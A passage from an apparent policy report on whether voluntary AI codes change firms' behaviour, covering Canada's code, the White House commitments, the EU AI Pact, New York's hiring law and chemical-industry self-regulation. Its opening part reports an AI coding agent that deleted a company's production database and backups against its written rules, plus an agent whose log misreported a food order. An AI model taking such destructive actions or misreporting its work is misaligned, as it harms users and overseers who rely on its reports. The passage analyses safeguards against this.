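| The token could delete databases | Disputed: Crane says nothing warned of it; Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the choice wasn't obvious |
| The backups were on the same volume | Yes, from Railway's documentation |
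| Deletion was immediate | Probably only by trying it on a spare database |
| The agent would break its written rules | Not on this task, though Crane cites earlier cases involving Cursor |

Logs could not have shown any of this in time, and only some of them are reliable enough to help afterwards. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may sound right without giving the actual cause. Agents' running records can be wrong too. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin's sessions, an agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order, and the user believed it, but the basket contained two. The record of the request that reached Railway is better evidence because the agent didn't write that record.

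The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry dated three days after the deletion, reports the loss of all backups and significant data loss, while the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions the recovery. Both databases include the case because Crane publicised it.

Requiring a person to approve each action quickly becomes less effective as a safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the lender's assistant moves 2,000 payment dates a month, an employee who had to approve every one would soon be approving them without reading. Under the seven-day limit, only longer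 extensions need approval, and if there are 100 of those a month, the employee can read them properly.

Switching an agent off also has limits as a safeguard. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a shutdown switch works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and that an action can be undone only if there is a safe state to return to. In the PocketOS incident, no employee could have reached a switch in nine seconds. The company was saved because Railway could still recover the data.

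The lender should therefore put its limits in ordinary software. The assistant gets its own access token, which lets it change payment dates only. The software blocks more than 50 changes an hour and saves each old date so staff can restore it. Cancelling the token stops the assistant even if the chat window stays open. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a letter telling a customer that a payment isn't due, so the system holds those letters for a day before sending them.

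## Whether signing a code changes what firms do

A lender that had already built these limits into its software could sign Canada's voluntary code without changing anything, and an observer would still see a signatory behaving well. Signing might lead another lender to discover that nobody reads its assistant's conversations, and to start reading them.

Careful firms have a good reason to sign a code they already meet, because signing requires little change and reassures customers. So if signatories behave better than other firms, it is hard to tell whether signing improved them or better firms were more likely to sign.

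### Evidence that would separate the two

| Evidence | If signing changed the firm | If the firm was already careful |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's practice before and after signing | Improves after the signing date | Stays much the same |
| Similar firms that did not sign | Improve less over the same period | Change about as much as the signatories |
| Checks by outsiders | Find new practices in use | Find good practices that are older than the signature |

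Comparing firms before and after they sign a code overstates its effect if firms that didn't sign are improving too. Suppose ten lenders sign a code, and a year later their staff read 500 chatbot conversations a month, up from 200. If staff at ten similar lenders that didn't sign went from reading 200 to 450, most of the rise had some other cause, such as cheaper monitoring software or a scandal at a competitor. The code accounts for about 50 of the extra 300 conversations.

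Even that figure assumes that signatories would otherwise have changed in the same way as non-signatories. A firm that has just hired a head of AI risk is more likely to sign a code, and would be more likely to improve even without one. Firms may also improve their practices before they sign, so some of the code's effect may come before the signing date. Signing might also stop a firm from cutting its reviewers in a bad year, which would appear as no change in a before-and-after record.

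### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who report security flaws in its AI systems, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

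Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for securing model weights against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. In the paper's tables that average is 23%, because Palantir has full marks there but zero in the text.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has sensible reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that the companies protect their weights badly. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) is stronger evidence that companies fell short, because a reward can attract reports only if outsiders know about it.

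Some scores are too generous. Anthropic got all four points for marking audio and images because it had no models that produce them. Those four points out of 30 are 13%, as much as Apple earned in total. Every company also got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by a US government institute.

The study's biggest limitation in showing whether the commitments changed what companies did is that it has no scores from before the commitments and none for companies that didn't sign. The researchers' automated search asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", although the first companies signed in July of that year and Apple a year later. Adobe earned a point for a content-labelling coalition it had founded in 2019. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that signatories publish a report after six months,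 partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

### Early and late signatories

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The companies that signed first score highest, but gradual change after signing doesn't explain the 24-point gap between the two 2023 groups. They signed only two months apart, and both then had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better when they signed.

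The case of Inflection, a small chatbot company, supports their reading. It signed in July 2023 but scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. The other six July signatories averaged 74%. All six are large model developers and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and their membership earned them points for sharing information. Their size and membership seem to matter more than when they signed. But one company can't settle the question, and other problems may have lowered Inflection's score.

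In the same data, Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, which had all signed Canada's code by the time of the scoring, averaged 49%, while the other five companies in the September group averaged about 42%. This gap is weak evidence that the Canadian code had an effect, because there were only three signatories and IBM may publish more than most companies. IBM later came first in the transparency index that Wan and colleagues compiled, far ahead of other companies that had made the same promises to the White House.

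### Where the 16 stand in the supply chain

None of the 16 firms is mainly a deployer in the way a bank or a retailer is. Palantir and Salesforce mainly sell software, and Scale AI mainly sells data and testing services to other AI companies. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Nvidia train models but earn most of their money from other products. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about firms like the lender.

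The White House asked all 16 companies for essentially the same things regardless of role, so a company that largely doesn't develop models still promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues call this approach one-size-fits-all and recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or roles. Canada's 2023 code already set separate measures for developers and managers.

The July 2023 version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best one. A company that never released a stronger model had arguably promised nothing that could be tested. The researchers scored each company's main model anyway, which was practical, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the company broke a promise.

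### Promises to publish a document

Outsiders can check whether a company has published what it promised to publish. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies signed commitments that included publishing a framework for handling severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Some of the other 12 may have published because of the promise, though OpenAI and Anthropic had started writing such documents before Seoul.

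A published framework can also change without much notice. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks to find changes that the companies didn't disclose. In one case, Anthropic announced that it was removing its hard unilateral commitments as a class. The new version dropped a commitment on deleting model weights, which the announcement didn't specifically mention. The current version of a policy doesn't show what the company used to promise, so anyone measuring change needs to save dated copies.

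### What firms told The Canadian Press

The Canadian Press asked several companies about Canada's code on its first anniversary, when it had 30 signatories. Their answers, which CKOM published on 27 September 2024, fit both explanations.

The consulting company CGI already had its own principles for using AI. Its vice-president for AI, Diane Gutiw, compared them with the code and found a lot of overlap, so the company was "quite comfortable signing". CGI signed because it already complied with the code, or believed it did.

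Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, said the company had always attacked its own systems to find weaknesses, and that signing Canada's code had encouraged it to do more. She gave no figures. Salesforce had also signed the White House commitments and the EU's AI Pact by then, so even a measured increase would be hard to attribute to the Canadian code.

Wang and colleagues also looked for adversarial testing at Salesforce. Using documents published up to three months after that interview, they gave the company no points on any of their three indicators for it. Goldman may well have been right, since the tests could have taken place without anyone publishing an account of them. But people outside the company have only one officer's statement and no way to check it.

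Kosta Starostin, Cohere's director of legal, said the company hadn't known what governments' priorities would be, and that the code made the way forward clearer. A developer in that position might do the same amount of safety work but choose different tasks, and a count of its policies or tests would not show the change.

Companies' reasons for not signing the code are weak evidence of how they behave. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, said Canada didn't need more "referees". Mark Doble, who runs the legal software company Alexi, called the code both "performative" and "overreach", two complaints that are hard to reconcile. Doble's main argument was that existing laws on employment, human rights, privacy and competition cover most of the problems. If he is right, a firm that obeys those laws could refuse to sign and behave just as well as a signatory.

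The interviews can't settle whether signing changed what firms did, because the people quoted were executives and company lawyers, who would be unlikely to volunteer that their firm had done nothing since signing. Canada's code also gives the public little other evidence, because signatories don't have to report to the government. A researcher could recover many of the signing dates from announcements. About a dozen firms had signed by launch day, eight joined in December 2023 and eight more in May 2024. But the researcher would also need a record of how each firm worked before it signed.

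### The EU's AI Pact

The EU's AI Pact is more informative about deployers than the White House commitments are. Organisations can pledge to prepare for the AI Act before its deadlines, and every pledge includes adopting an AI governance strategy, identifying systems likely to count as high-risk, and improving staff's AI literacy. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), more than 230 organisations had pledged by December 2025. Of these, 63% were both providers and deployers, and another 18% were deployers only. A further 5% were neither, according to a note to the Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*.

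The Commission announced that all the pledgers had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three commitments, and that more than half had gone further, for example by strengthening human oversight. Initiating a process is a very low bar, since a firm could claim to have done so after one meeting about its AI strategy.

The Commission had also received only 105 reports, because firms submit theirs 12 months after joining. It doesn't explain how it knows what the other 125 or more firms had done. The firms write the reports, and nobody outside seems to have checked them.

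The pact is also hard to use as evidence because the law was coming anyway. A bank that listed its high-risk systems in 2025 may have done so to keep its pledge, or because it expected to need the list when the rules began in August 2026. The later delay to the rules could help separate these motives. If pledgers kept working towards the old date while similar firms put the work aside, the pledge probably made a difference. The firms' next reports could show this if the Commission asked when they did the work.

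Even so, joining the pact may be useful to a deployer. The Commission ran webinars, and larger firms shared tools and advice with smaller ones. A company with one IT manager may benefit more from this free help than from any promise.

### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich to limit deceptive AI content in elections. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, lists three chances the companies had to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates for September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December.

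| Who asked | Share of companies that answered |
|---|---|
| Senator Warner | 85% |
| The accord's own website | Less than half |
| Brennan Center | 44% (12 of 27) |

The companies had promised to be transparent with the public, but they were far more willing to answer the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee than to update their own websites. This suggests that how firms respond depends at least as much on who asks as on what they have signed. An industry department that wrote to its 46 signatories would probably get more answers than a university.

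Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. The answers varied widely in quality. Google gave Warner details such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without describing what they did.

The Brennan Center graded each company on its best answer to each commitment and accepted what the companies said without verifying it, so its figures are closer to an upper limit on what the public could learn than to a measure of what the companies did. It also excused firms from commitments that didn't fit their business, such as content moderation for the chip designer Arm. Wang and colleagues gave such firms full credit instead, at least for marking audio and images. Excusing them seems better, because unearned points inflate the average.

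### New York City's hiring law

Binding rules are one possible remedy if voluntary codes are hard to check, and New York City has imposed such rules on deployers. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

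*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students, acting as job seekers, looked for signs of compliance at 391 employers. Of these employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants, in a city where many employers use hiring software.

Employers that published no audit had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides this for itself, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and the title of *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty.

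Employers also have a reason to withhold audit results. A fine can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing one, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and an audit that showed bias could help the people suing. Some employers may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided not to publish it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and could match audits to about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. New York City kept no public collection of them. Some employers or auditors erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy. So even firms that published audits often left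 no record that would show whether anything had changed.

The audits compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, which can hide differences in how often it wrongly rejects them. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In the test on past borrowers, the lender's scoring tool approved 89% of group A and 75% of group B, a ratio of 0.84, so it would have passed. Yet it refused reliable borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and that tools that seemed to pass could fail once those applicants were taken into account.

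### Enforcement of the hiring law

The agency in charge had little capacity to enforce the rules. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told city councillors that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue an "education-first approach".

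Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that casts doubt on the complaint figures. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their test calls never reached the agency. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how employers behaved. The agency had also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

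The law made some employers publish figures that job seekers and researchers could read. But firms could decide that it didn't apply to them, and the regulator waited for complaints, so the law produced about as much visible evidence as a voluntary code might have. It also put the whole duty on the employer, although the vendor usually holds the data an auditor needs. The lender would face the same difficulty with its scoring tool.

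A better test of binding rules may be under way. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought a more aggressive style from the Federal Trade Commission and has more staff and a larger budget. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The wording of the hiring law has not changed, so if many more employers post audits in 2027, enforcement is the most likely reason. Researchers could measure any increase by repeating the students' search on the same 391 employers.

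### What the chemical industry's code did

AI codes are too young to have long-term results, but the US chemical industry has had its own codes since the late 1980s. Companies in its main trade association joined a programme called Responsible Care and promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In its early years, the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members that did not follow the codes.

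*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Supporters expected membership to spread good habits, while critics expected firms to enjoy the reputation without doing the work. The results favoured the critics. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than the industry as a whole, Lenox told a student newspaper (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The paper's abstract concludes that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

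That comparison alone couldn't show that membership caused the slow progress, because the firms had chosen to join. A company with old, dirty plants might be both keener to join and slower to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on finding something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't affect its plants' pollution in any other way. If plants owned by firms exposed to that influence pollute differently from the rest, membership is the likely cause.

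With this method, the question becomes whether such a push exists, and economists often disagree about that. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective while others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or worse. They cite King and Lenox, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, as finding that a programme can be counter-productive.

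The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. To isolate the effect of membership, they used the pressure that pollution regulators put on firms, which they argue makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't affect accidents at its plants. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the company that owns the plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that carries over to AI, a code would do most where the firm itself suffers from failure, as the lender would from leaked account data, and least where customers bear the loss without noticing.

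According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the trade association made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005. The paper compares 1,460 plants before and after that change, members against statistically similar non-members. The same design could be used to study an AI code that added audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that outside auditors now check nearly 1,200 member plants.

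The association also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figure for non-members, so readers can't tell whether the programme contributed. King and Lenox found that members in their study were also getting cleaner, but no faster than non-members.

Researchers could compare members with non-members only because US law made both groups report their toxic emissions. Most AI deployers have no similar reporting duty. Signatories to Canada's code may choose to count their failures, but nobody has counted failures at the firms that didn't sign.

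### Testing Canada's six measures for managers

A firm that signs Canada's code as a manager commits to six measures if its system is available to the public. An outsider can check one of them fairly well.

| Measure | What an outsider can check | Record that would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the system as AI | Use it and see | Saved copies of the chatbot's greeting from before and after signing |
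| Monitor for harm, then tell the developer or restrict use | Report a fault and see whether anything changes | Conversations read each month, and dates of faults, reports and restrictions |
| Reduce cyber-security risks | Whether the firm publishes the date and scope of an independent test | Test reports, with the date of each repair |
| Run a risk management framework | Whether a policy exists, if the firm publishes it | Earlier versions, and decisions that the policy altered |
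| Assess foreseeable harms | Nothing, unless the firm publishes the assessment | An assessment dated before launch, with the changes it led to |
| Share risk information | Nothing, although the developer would know | Dated messages to the developer and other firms |

Outside researchers don't need a firm's permission to test whether its chatbot identifies itself as an AI. They could put a question to the chatbots of signatories and of similar firms that didn't sign, and note which ones say they are AI. Archived copies of the websites might show what the chatbots said a year earlier.

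Canada's list has only about eight deployers, so even a real effect would be hard to detect by comparing them with similar firms that haven't signed. If half of all firms label their chatbots clearly, a random group of eight would include six or more that do 14% of the time, so finding six among the signatories could easily be luck. The EU labelling code has 219 signatories in its deployers' section. With 200 signatories and 200 similar firms, a difference between 50% and 65% would show up clearly in most such comparisons. The law already requires both groups to label deepfakes, so the comparison would measure what signing adds to a legal duty.

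The other five measures need the firm's own records. If the lender signed on 1 March 2027, it might compare the year before with the year after:

| | Year before signing | Year after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that staff read each month | 500 | 500 |
| Confirmed faults in the assistant | 12 | 14 |
| Faults that staff found before any customer complained | 3 | 9 |
| Faults reported to the model's host | 1 | 5 |
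| Typical time from finding a fault to restricting the assistant | 6 days | 2 days |

After signing, the lender's staff found faults sooner and acted on them faster. They read no more than before and the number of confirmed faults rose, so those two rows alone would suggest that signing did nothing. But a rise in confirmed faults can mean either a worse assistant or a more attentive firm. The share of faults that staff found before a customer did is a better guide, if customers complain as readily as they used to.

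None of this proves that the code was the cause. The lender might have hired a better manager that spring. Its minutes could help if they record a decision to read more conversations about repayment and give the commitment to monitor as the reason. A firm can write such an entry for show, but it would have to do so at the time, and the entry could be checked against the reading logs.

ISED could collect this with little effort by asking each new signatory for one page of figures on the day it signs and another a year later. Anthropic already keeps a public page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about them, which Wang and colleagues praise as a model. A firm that knows it will have to show improvement has a reason to make its starting point look bad, so the lender should take its first figures from logs that its software dated before anyone proposed signing.
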